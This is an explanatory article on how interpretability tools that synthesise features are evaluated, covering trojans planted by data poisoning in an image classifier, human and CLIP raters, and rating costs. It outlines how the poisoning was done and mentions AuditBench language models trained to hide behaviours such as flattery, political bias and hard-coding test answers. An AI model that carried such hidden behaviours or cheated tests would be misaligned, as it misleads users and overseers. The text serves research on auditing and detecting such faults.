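# Automated and human evaluation of interpretability tools: checking whether a synthesised feature matches a hidden one

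## What does it mean for a synthesised feature to match a hidden one?

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out which features of an input a neural network responds to and how those features lead to its output. Some use feature synthesis, which means constructing an input from scratch, usually by optimisation, to trigger a chosen response in the network. The result, called a synthesised feature, may be a whole image, a small patch to paste into an image, or a piece of text. A researcher looks at it and draws a conclusion about the network, but that conclusion is hard to check because nobody has a list of what the network learned in training. Researchers therefore test the tools on networks in which they have hidden a feature themselves, and check whether the tool's output matches it. People have usually judged the match. Whether a formula or another model could do this instead depends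 first on which of several meanings of "match" is used.

### How a tool builds an image

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, commonly have 1,000 classes. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

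Training a classifier means adjusting its internal weights until it labels most images correctly. Activation maximisation, the basic technique of feature synthesis, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. A program starts with random noise or a blank image and computes the score of the chosen class. It then computes the gradient of that score, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if the pixel's value went up slightly. The program shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, then repeats these steps. Each new image is x + ε · ∂s(x)/∂x, where x is the current image, s(x) the score and ε the step size. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to work by Erhan, Bengio and others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, first applied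 it to ImageNet classifiers. The same procedure works for a single neuron inside the network, with that neuron's activation as s(x).

Simonyan and colleagues chose to raise the class score rather than the probability. The probability of "cicada" can go up because the scores of the other classes go down, without the image becoming any more cicada-like. They also tried raising the probability, and got less distinct images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reports the same experience but leaves the reason open, since the softmax may just be harder to optimise through. A weakness of the raw score, which Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, is that an image built to raise it for "hartebeest" is likely to raise it for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike.

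Searching a collection of photographs for the ones with the highest score would be simpler, but a collection holds only the features that somebody has already photographed, and a high-scoring photograph of a bird on a branch leaves it unclear whether the bird or the branch raised the score. Synthesis avoids both problems, but if the program only raises the score, it usually ends with an image that no person can interpret. In one example from the survey, the network labels the final image "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained coloured noise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by the same three researchers, had already presented such images, to which networks assigned a familiar class with 99.99% confidence.

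The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for images that look unnatural in some specified way. The program then looks for the image x that will

maximise s(x) − λR(x).

As before, s(x) is the response under study. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what the designer considers reasonable, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to s(x). At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect and the noise returns. As λ grows, the penalty outweighs s(x), and the result approaches whichever image has the lowest penalty, for example a flat grey one, regardless of what the network has learned.

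Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R(x), which discourages extreme intensities. Another common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and suppresses speckle. Many tools also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This adds no term to the formula, but it eliminates patterns that work only at one exact position. These techniques are still in common use. *SALVE* (2025) combines all three, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies random transformations and total variation to models that generate images. The strongest form of regularisation restricts the search to images that a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, can generate.

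These techniques make the image readable, but they also affect what it shows. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is a statistical prior, an assumption about what images look like that doesn't depend on the network, and the finished picture mixes it with the feature. Total variation, for instance, penalises real edges along with noise, so a tool that relies on it may blur away the tines of a fork even where the network depends on them. A learned generator produces the most photographic results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that one may no longer be able to tell what came from the network and what came from the generator. So neither a convincing picture of a fork nor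 a smudge is enough to establish whether the network responds to forks.

### A fault with a known answer

A trojan is a fault planted in a network so that one specific input feature, the trigger, causes a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans to test interpretability tools. One makes the network label images containing a fork as cicadas.

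The team used data poisoning to make a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, associate forks with the class "cicada". They ran a separate detector over the training photographs to find ones that included a fork, then relabelled roughly one in every 1,500 images as "cicada" without changing the pixels. Two more passes through the training data were enough to implant the association. They had picked "cicada" at random from the 1,000 classes and made sure that "fork" was not one of them. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of the problem.

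Networks also learn associations of this kind without anyone planting them. Casper and colleagues compare the fork trojan to the way any ImageNet classifier learns to associate forks with classes of food. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a United States intelligence research programme, call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. If a tool applied to the class "cow" produces a picture of grass, the picture might expose a real fault or might be a by-product of the regulariser, and the tester would need independent evidence about the network to tell which. With the fork trojan, the tester changed the labels and so already knows what the tool should find. A tool that produces something other than a fork when applied to "cicada" has missed the planted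 fault.

The answer key is incomplete, however, because it records only what the testers put in and not everything the network responds to. The class "cicada" also has ordinary features, such as wings and segmented bodies, so a tool that raises the cicada score may well draw an insect. That insect correctly shows something that raises the score, but it earns no marks in the test. Tagade and Rumbelow had this problem when they entered a contest built on the same trojaned network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that simply maximising the class score tended to bring out the strong natural features of the class and obscure the trojan. Two other entrants added a penalty for resemblance to the target class to avoid this.

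Planting one fault can also create others. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that people who didn't know the original trigger could construct several others that also worked on a poisoned classifier. A tool that found one of these would have found a real weakness but would again score nothing. The test may also overstate a tool's ability. Casper and colleagues (2023) caution that planted trojans may be much easier to find than the faults engineers meet in practice, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output.

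### Three things a match can mean

A tester who knows the hidden trigger still has to decide what counts as a match. A resemblance test checks whether the synthesised feature looks like the trigger, or reads like it if the feature is text. A functional test feeds the synthesised feature to the network and checks whether it causes the same output as the trigger, which for the fork is the label "cicada". A third test shows the feature to a person and checks whether they can name the trigger. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the fork example shows.

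A synthesised feature can pass the functional test without resembling the hidden one. A patch of coloured static might make the network answer "cicada" every time someone pastes it into a photograph, yet nobody who saw the patch would say "fork". The fooling images of 2014 show that such patterns are not hard to make. Security researchers reconstruct triggers in order to disarm them, and *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that these reconstructions have often looked little like the original.

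A flawless photograph of a fork would resemble the trigger as closely as any synthesised feature could, and anyone could name it. Yet this trojan's success rate on validation images was only 30.8%, so the network did not classify most images containing a fork as "cicada". A functional test that used a single image would more likely than not reject the trigger itself. A functional test therefore has to average over many images and compare the result with the rate for the real trigger, not with 100%.

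A person can also name the trigger when the tool produces no picture that could resemble it. Nicolson's entry in the 2024 competition, TextCAVs, outputs words. It estimates how sensitive a class score is to a concept, makes the same estimate for an ordinary network without the trojan, and lists the concepts for which the two differ most. Nicolson named all four triggers that the organisers had kept secret: spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant. A list with "fork" near the top would reveal the trigger of the cicada trojan just as directly. But one cannot paste a word into a photograph, so a functional test would first require turning the word into an image, and the result would depend partly on that image.

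Perhaps the most common case is a synthesised image that resembles the trigger but doesn't let a viewer name it. Suppose a tool produces four bright parallel bars on a dark background, and the trigger is a fork. Someone with a photograph of a fork beside the image would see the tines at once, but someone without it might say "comb" or "radiator". How much of the trigger people can name therefore depends on what else they are shown, and the survey that Casper and colleagues ran in 2023 gave participants a lot of help. They saw ten images from one tool and chose which of eight features the images resembled. The bars need only look more like a fork than like the seven alternatives, so the resemblance can be weak. Free naming removes the options, but then someone has to judge near misses. The competition's organisers accepted "wooden spoon" for spoon and "flowerpot" for potted plant, but rejected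 "Christmas tree" for potted plant.

A synthesised feature that meets every criterion can still mislead. Suppose the tool draws a recognisable fork, the network labels it "cicada", and a viewer says "fork". The network may be reacting to a faint texture in the drawing that the viewer didn't notice. Casper and colleagues call such details "hidden motifs" and say that only further testing can rule them out. The obvious test is to show the network photographs of real forks, which share the shape but not the texture, and see whether it still labels them "cicada" at about the expected rate.

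### Judging a tool and using one

So far the person in the story has been a rater, someone who scores a tool against a known answer. The tools exist for somebody else: an engineer with a network whose faults are unknown. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew up a classification of evaluations that keeps the two apart. What they call application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified version of it, which is cheaper and allows more participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all and relies on some formal stand-in for quality; Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. (Their "functionally-grounded" is a broader idea than the functional test described above. A formula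 for visual resemblance would also qualify.)

The fork survey is human-grounded. Its participants knew there was something to find, chose from eight options that always included the right answer, and never used the network. An engineer doesn't know whether there is a fault or which of the 1,000 classes it affects, and has no list of options. But an engineer can test guesses, so four bright bars that a rater can't identify may still be enough. The engineer can try a comb, a radiator and a fork on the network and see how each affects the label.

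A tool can therefore do well with a judge and badly with a user, or the reverse. The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. They gave the tool user's role to an investigator agent, a language model that could question each trained model and use various tools. Some tools did well when judged on their output alone but did not improve the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

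In one case the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into the code. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and it returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knew about the cheating could reasonably have called these features relevant, but the agent did not know about it, so it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The same tool helped with models that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. With one type of training, the agent identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. Sometimes the agent did not use its tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs where it had one that let the target continue raw text.

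The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Like the fork trojan, the behaviours in their targets were trained in on purpose, so they may be easier to detect than ones that arise by themselves.

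## Why are people the usual judges, and what do they cost and get wrong?

An interpretability tool should help people understand a network, so the most direct way to test it is to show people its output and ask them a question they could not answer without it. Even Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), who set out to replace human raters in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, call the goal of understanding a network "inherently human-centric". Researchers also have a practical reason to rely on people, because some automatic scores that looked sensible turned out to have little to do with how much a tool helped anyone.

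### Automatic scores that missed what helped people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied attribution maps, heatmaps that mark the pixels that counted for or against a network's label. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, while others saw three similar training photographs from the predicted class. The researchers measured success by how often participants correctly accepted or rejected the label.

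Researchers usually grade such heatmaps without participants, by checking whether they agree with a box somebody has drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", the hottest point has to fall inside the box. Intersection over union is the area the heatmap and box share, divided by the area they cover together. A third score counts a heatmap as correct if a box drawn around its hot region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human one. Nguyen and colleagues computed all three for 150 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 150 from a collection of dog breeds, then correlated them with people's accuracy on the same photographs. For GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, the correlations on ImageNet were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dogs and for the other heatmap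 method on both collections.

Measurement error probably explains part of this. The design guaranteed only two participants for each combination of photograph and explanation, so the accuracy estimate for any one photograph is rough, and random error pulls a correlation towards zero. The scores measure how well a heatmap locates the object. But people often decided correctly even when the heatmap largely missed it, which suggests that they didn't need this help because they could already see where the object was.

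The result supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that researchers should run experiments with people before relying on a formula, which requires good human data. It concerns three scores for heatmaps, so it doesn't prove that every automated judge of synthesised features would fail.

### The two-choice experiment

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure how well synthesised images help people predict how units in a network behave. They used GoogLeNet, an image classifier that earlier work on feature synthesis had studied closely. Each unit was a feature map, the grid of one learned pattern detector's responses across an image, and its activation was the average of that grid.

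In each trial, one side of the screen shows reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other side shows reference images that activate it very weakly. Between them are two photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the unit strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. In the synthetic condition, the reference images come from the method described in *Feature Visualization*. In the natural condition, they are ImageNet photographs that produce extreme activations, which the team had included as a simple baseline.

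Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised images and in 92% with natural ones, which were the baseline. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, at 72% against 91%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't, so raters without that knowledge could be recruited more cheaply.

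Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage because the photographs in the middle are natural too. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on them. This argument is weaker for a network with a trojan, because the tester may have no photograph that contains the trigger.

The participants in this experiment compare pictures and never say what the unit responds to. A person can see that two images share a pattern without having a word for it. The experiment uses people to measure how alike images are, so a program that compares images could take the same test.

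### Nine models and 130,000 responses

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger version on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. They covered 767 units from nine image models and collected 133,310 responses, which they published as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset. Thirty people judged each unit, and its interpretability score was the share of correct answers.

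They wanted to know whether larger models and larger training sets make units easier to understand. They found no sign of it: none of the newer models scored better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With natural reference images, scores were around 80%. Synthesised images helped less in every model for which the team tried them. (They left them out for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they found no sound way of producing them.)

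Getting usable answers took much of the effort. The team admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, gave them practice trials, and added five obvious questions to the 40 that counted. They also rejected anyone who finished too fast or nearly always clicked the same position. Only 76,000 responses passed every check. About a fifth of the rejected responses failed only because the worker had already taken part.

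Each completed task cost $2.79, or about seven cents per scored judgement. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, who later used the dataset to calibrate an automated score, put the cost of the whole study at $12,000 or more. That paid for a small sample of each network. Covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. They estimate that covering every unit in 835 vision models would cost more than a billion dollars. Language models raise the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that a single sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. A benchmark with twelve trojans needs far fewer ratings, but the tester has to pay for new ones whenever a developer changes a tool.

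### Four sources of bias

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made their task as easy as possible by choosing the two photographs from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues began the same way, then repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthesised reference images. It also fell steeply with natural ones, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The activations formed one smooth distribution, so the reference images were probably still relevant to the milder photographs. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy in the harder one. A score like 82% therefore measures how well people predict a unit's response at its extremes, and is little evidence of how well they predict its response to ordinary photographs.

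**Guessing under forced choice.** A participant who has learned nothing still gets half of the two-choice questions right. If a share k of the answers rests on knowledge and the rest are coin flips, the expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2.

By this formula, 82% correct corresponds to k = 64%, and 92% corresponds to k = 84%. The formula is crude because people often have a hunch, which is neither knowledge nor a random guess. Asking participants how confident they are should help separate lucky answers from the others. It did with natural images, where more confident answers were more often right in almost all models. With synthesised images, this held for two models at most. Borowski and colleagues also looked through their trials and were often surprised that participants had found the right image, for reasons they could not identify. Offering more options reduces the problem but does not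 remove it. In the trojan survey, which had eight options, chance was 12.5%, yet some correct answers were still misleading.

People find faces in clouds, and a regulariser gives noise the kind of structure that encourages this. None of these experiments measured how often it misleads a rater. The closest evidence comes from a control condition in the heatmap study by Nguyen and colleagues. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. On ImageNet they judged 72.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 72.4% for no heatmap. An image that carried no information about the classifier was about as useful as one computed from it. On dog photographs slightly altered to fool the classifier, adding a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make people agree with the wrong label. A synthesised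 image that vaguely resembles a dog might persuade a rater in the same way, but this is an extrapolation from a different kind of picture.

Researchers tend to publish their clearest images, which may give readers too good an impression of a method. Borowski and colleagues tested this by comparing units that the *Feature Visualization* team had picked out as interpretable with units drawn at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of reference image. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Borowski's team also had to pick the "interpretable" units for two layers themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided the selection problem by choosing layers and units at random. The problem returns in a trojan test whenever a tool produces more images than raters can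 look at, because somebody has to choose which ones to show them.

### Faults that leave no visible trace

Careful raters can still miss a fault if the tool's pictures don't show it. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) examined how often this happens. They applied five visualisation methods to 24 image classifiers with a known abnormality and 12 normal ones that differed only in the random seed used for training. Four of the methods produce heatmaps. The fifth, Caricatures, is a form of feature synthesis that takes a photograph and builds an image that excites one layer of the network in the same way.

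If a method reveals an abnormality, its picture for the abnormal model should differ from its pictures for the normal ones. Denain and Steinhardt measured this with an anomaly score,

A = (average distance from the suspect picture to the normal pictures) / (average distance among the normal pictures).

A value well above 1 means the suspect picture stands out. The distance measure was LPIPS, a formula that compares two images through the internal activations of a neural network and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A method counted as detecting a model if the model's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal model.

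All five methods detected the models trained on very noisy images, but an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed those too. None detected the three models trained without any pictures of one class, or the model trained on photographs with blurred faces. Results for the other subtle faults depended on the method. Caricatures detected all six models with trojans but only one of the four trained on images with the class number printed in a corner. Integrated Gradients, one of the heatmap methods, detected all four of the models trained on numbered images but only one of the six with trojans.

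Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether a method could pick out the photographs on which a model misbehaves. They calculated how often a random problem photograph had a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, which would be 50% for a useless method. In 54% of the results, this figure was between 40% and 60%, a range they could not distinguish from chance. The heatmaps scored at least 94% on trojans for every method and model. Caricatures mostly did poorly on trojans, even though they had detected all six models.

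A person might notice a difference that LPIPS misses, but when Denain and Steinhardt looked at examples, they also found the pictures from a normal model and a subtly faulty one very similar. With two other versions of the distance, a few methods detected one of the faulty models that every method had missed, but the general pattern didn't change. The tests were also easier than real auditing, because half of the trojans came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, and an engineer rarely has a dozen clean copies of a network for comparison. Where the pictures really are the same, more raters won't help an engineer find the fault, but raters who see no difference still give the right answer for someone evaluating the tool.

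### Getting more out of each rating

Individual raters also make obvious mistakes, but these don't necessarily change how the tools rank. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) compares four heatmap methods and a random baseline on photographs of food. The workers differed greatly in ability and diligence, yet the ranking was the same with an average of 0.3 workers per image and method as with ten.

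Estimating how good a tool is takes more care than ranking it against others. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper way to do this for tools that describe a unit in words. Raters see a description, such as "dog", with 15 images and tick the images that match. The score is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept. It counts weak and medium activations as well as strong ones, which deals with the bias towards the extremes. But having people label all 50,000 images in the dataset costs about $600 for each pair of unit and description, and a study of a few thousand units could cost a million dollars.

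A random sample of the images would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none. The team therefore samples images in proportion to how much each is likely to contribute to the correlation. This depends on whether the concept is present, which is what the raters are there to find out, so a model called SigLIP supplies a provisional guess. Like CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space so that their similarity can be computed, SigLIP estimates how well a text fits an image. The probability of choosing image x is

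q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x),

where q_SigLIP is the distribution based on the guesses and p gives every image the same chance. The second term ensures that images SigLIP has wrongly dismissed still have a chance of selection. Each chosen image then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), so the ones that the procedure favours don't distort the result. This reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

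To deal with mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues combine the ratings with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each rating. They estimated that workers answer wrongly about 23% of the time. Suppose the prior is 5% and two of three raters tick an image. A majority vote would accept the concept as present. Bayes' rule gives

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15,

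because when a concept is rare, two mistaken raters are more likely than one. If SigLIP had put the prior at 50%, the same three ratings would give 77%. Combining ratings in this way reduces the number needed per image by a factor of about three.

A task with 15 images costs $0.06 including fees, or $0.004 per judgement. An earlier version of the study used 90 images and two raters for each pair of unit and description:

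90 × 2 × $0.004 = $0.72.

The final version doubled the number of images and added a third rater:

180 × 3 × $0.004 = $2.16.

That comes to $2,160 for 1,000 pairs. The team estimates that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy, some 40 times as much. The cheaper scores still have an expected error of 20% to 25% in the correlation.

The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.19 for one model and 0.27 for the other on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers scored 0.77 when rating images in a separate validation test. Some of the crowd's disagreement came from the descriptions, because one tool occasionally returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which gave raters nothing to look for in a photograph.

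The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Guided sampling cut the error to about a seventh of that from random sampling when SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, but barely reduced it when SigLIP did little better than chance. SigLIP could well do this poorly on an odd trigger.

SigLIP also influences the scores. On one of the two models, the same ratings gave the best tool, Linear Explanations, an average correlation of 0.10 with a fixed prior of 5% and 0.25 with SigLIP's guesses as the prior. Linear Explanations relies on a version of SigLIP, so the second prior may favour it. It came first with either prior, but with the fixed prior its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant on either model.

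Oikarinen and colleagues also tested automatic scoring with SigLIP, without human raters. In a validation test on ten units, with ImageNet's labels as the right answers, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per pair, or as 100 ratings per pair combined with SigLIP's guesses. They recommend SigLIP alone when the budget allows fewer than 100 ratings per pair, and the combination for 100 to 1,000. Beyond that, at a cost of about $4 per pair, human ratings alone were the most accurate.

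## What happened when people and CLIP took the same test?

SigLIP did well at rating ordinary photographs, the kind of image such models learn from. Synthesised features are harder to judge because many are smears of colour or fragments of objects that no camera would record. Casper and colleagues made the earliest known comparison of people with an automated judge on such images in the 2023 study that introduced the fork trojan. They gave 1,000 people and CLIP a multiple-choice test about the output of nine tools. People recognised far more of the triggers, and the team concluded that human trials should remain the standard until automated methods improve. But the team marked people and CLIP differently, and a judge that recognises few triggers may still be able to tell which tool is better.

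### Twelve trojans of three types

The fork is one of four natural-feature trojans that the team planted in the ResNet-50 in the same way. The other three are apple, sandwich and donut. The network also has four patch trojans and four style trojans.

For a patch trojan, the team pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. The pictures were a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, each 64 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. They varied the patch's colours and position and blurred its edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect a sharp border. For a style trojan, they used style transfer, which redraws a photograph with the colours and textures of another picture. The four styles were jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain.

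Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image, and the other half work only on images of one class. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should have no effect on other classes. To teach the network this restriction, the team also pasted the star into an equal number of images from other classes and kept those images' original labels.

### Nine tools

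Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten that best met the tool's own optimisation objective. A formula therefore chose the images, which ruled out hand-picking the clearest ones. The tools work as follows:

- TABOR, a security method for reconstructing triggers, optimises a patch under penalties on its size and intensity.
- Target Fourier visualisation raises the score of the trojan's target class, using an image that the program represents as a sum of waves.
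- Inner Fourier visualisation does the same for ten neurons inside the network that strongly affect the target class.
- Target CPPN visualisation raises the class score, using an image drawn by a small pattern-producing network.
- Inner CPPN visualisation applies that technique to the ten inner neurons.
- Adversarial Patch optimises the pixels of a patch that produces the target label when pasted at random places in different images.
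- RFLA-Perturb ("robust feature-level adversary") changes the internal activations of an image generator until it outputs such a patch.
- RFLA-Gen retrains the generator itself, which can then output many different patches.
- SNAFUE looks through about 265,000 pieces of natural images for ones that affect the network in much the same way as the RFLA patches.

RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE were new in this study. SNAFUE retrieves real images instead of constructing new ones, so its output is not strictly a synthesised feature. The team included it because people often struggle to describe machine-made images.

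### How people answered

The team ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined their output. Each survey went to 100 contractors, and nobody could take more than one because the surveys had the same correct answers. Every survey had a question for each trojan and an attention check with an unmistakable image. The team discarded the responses of anyone who failed the check.

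With ten images and eight options per question, a random guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. For patch and style trojans, the options were pictures. For natural features they were words, and the alternatives to "fork" were car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. With 100 participants, the standard error of any single result is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points.

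### How CLIP answered

CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The team computed this similarity between each synthesised image and each of the eight options. They then turned the eight similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

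p_i = exp(m · c_i) / Σ_j exp(m · c_j).

Here c_i is the similarity between the image and option i, m is a fixed multiplier, and the sum runs over all eight options. CLIP's mark for the image was its confidence in the correct option, meaning the probability for that option.

For seven of the tools, the team averaged the marks of the ten images. For the two inner-neuron tools, each of the ten images shows a different neuron, and most of those neurons may have nothing to do with the trigger, so the team used only the image that CLIP had classified most confidently. They recorded CLIP's confidence in the correct option for that image.

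### The scores

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the correct trigger, except in the last row, which gives CLIP's percentage confidence in the correct option. Each column for the three types shows the average of the published scores for four trojans.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
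| Target Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial Patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
| People, average of the nine tools | 33 | 14 | 40 | 29 |
| CLIP, average of the nine tools | 12 | 8 | 20 | 13 |

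With every tool, people's average recognition rate over the twelve trojans was below 50%. RFLA-Perturb came closest at 47%. Showing people the output of all nine tools together raised this to 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely by trojan and tool. With RFLA-Gen, everyone recognised the sandwich but only 1% recognised the fork, whereas 98% recognised the fork with RFLA-Perturb.

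No tool worked well on style trojans. The best result was 45%, for TABOR on jellybeans, and there is reason to doubt it. The trojans themselves were strong, producing the wrong label in 82% to 100% of validation images. Natural features did so in only 31% to 43%, yet people recognised them most often. A strong link between trigger and output evidently does not guarantee a picture that people can interpret. One possible reason the tools did poorly on style trojans is that most of them build a compact patch, which can show an object but not a change to the look of a whole scene.

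CLIP's average confidence in the correct option was 13%, barely above the 12.5% it would have had if it had spread its confidence evenly across the options. Two trojans, clownfish and sandwich, accounted for more than half of that average, and CLIP averaged 7% on the other ten. Casper and colleagues describe people as more consistent than CLIP. Averaged over the nine tools, people scored above 12.5% on every trojan except wood grain, whereas CLIP did so on only four. CLIP's average was higher than people's only on sandwich, at 54% against 43%.

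The fork produced one of the widest gaps between people and CLIP. With four of the tools, between 71% and 98% of people chose "fork". CLIP's confidence in that answer was 5% or lower with every tool.

### A share of people is not a degree of confidence

People's score is the share who chose the correct option, while CLIP's is the average confidence it assigned to that option. These scores can differ greatly even when people and CLIP rate the similarities the same way. Suppose the images look slightly more like a fork than like any of the alternatives. If all 100 participants notice this and choose the fork, the tool scores 100%. CLIP's score depends on how much more similar the images are to the fork than to the alternatives, and on the multiplier.

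Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the correct option and 0.27 with each of the seven others. With a multiplier of 100, CLIP's confidence in the correct option is

1 / (1 + 7 · exp(−100 × 0.03)) ≈ 0.74.

With a multiplier of 10, it is

1 / (1 + 7 · exp(−10 × 0.03)) ≈ 0.16.

The correct option ranks first in both cases, so CLIP would have got the question right if the test had counted CLIP's first choice as its answer, as it did for people.

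Casper and colleagues don't state which multiplier they used, but it was probably large, because a small one would have pulled every score towards 12.5%, and CLIP's scores range from 0% to 95%. If the seven wrong options are equally similar to the image, a confidence of 95% requires the correct option to lead by about 0.05 in similarity with a multiplier of 100, but by 0.49 with a multiplier of 10. A lead of 0.49 would be very large on a scale from −1 to 1. CLIP's low scores therefore mostly reflect confidence in wrong options.

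For the fork, one can check this without knowing the multiplier. An option that ranks first among eight must have at least an eighth of the total confidence, or 12.5%. If CLIP's average confidence in the fork over ten images was 5%, the fork can have ranked first for at most four of them, and only if it got about 12.5% on each of those four and almost nothing on the other six. Scoring CLIP by its first choice would probably have raised some of its marks but could not have closed the gap on the fork.

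The same check is much less informative for the test as a whole. A judge could average 13% confidence in the right option by narrowly favouring it every time, or by being certain and usually wrong, so we can't tell from the published scores how many questions CLIP would have passed under the rules that applied to people.

### Ten images at once or one at a time

People saw all ten images together and gave one answer. A participant who recognised a donut in one image could ignore the nine that showed nothing in particular. CLIP had to judge each image separately, and the nine uninformative ones counted as much as the good one. If CLIP was certain of the donut in one image and spread its confidence evenly over the eight options for the rest, its score would be

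(1 + 9 × 0.125) / 10 ≈ 0.21.

A person with the same perception as CLIP would answer correctly. Averaging therefore puts CLIP at a disadvantage whenever a tool produces a few good images among many poor ones.

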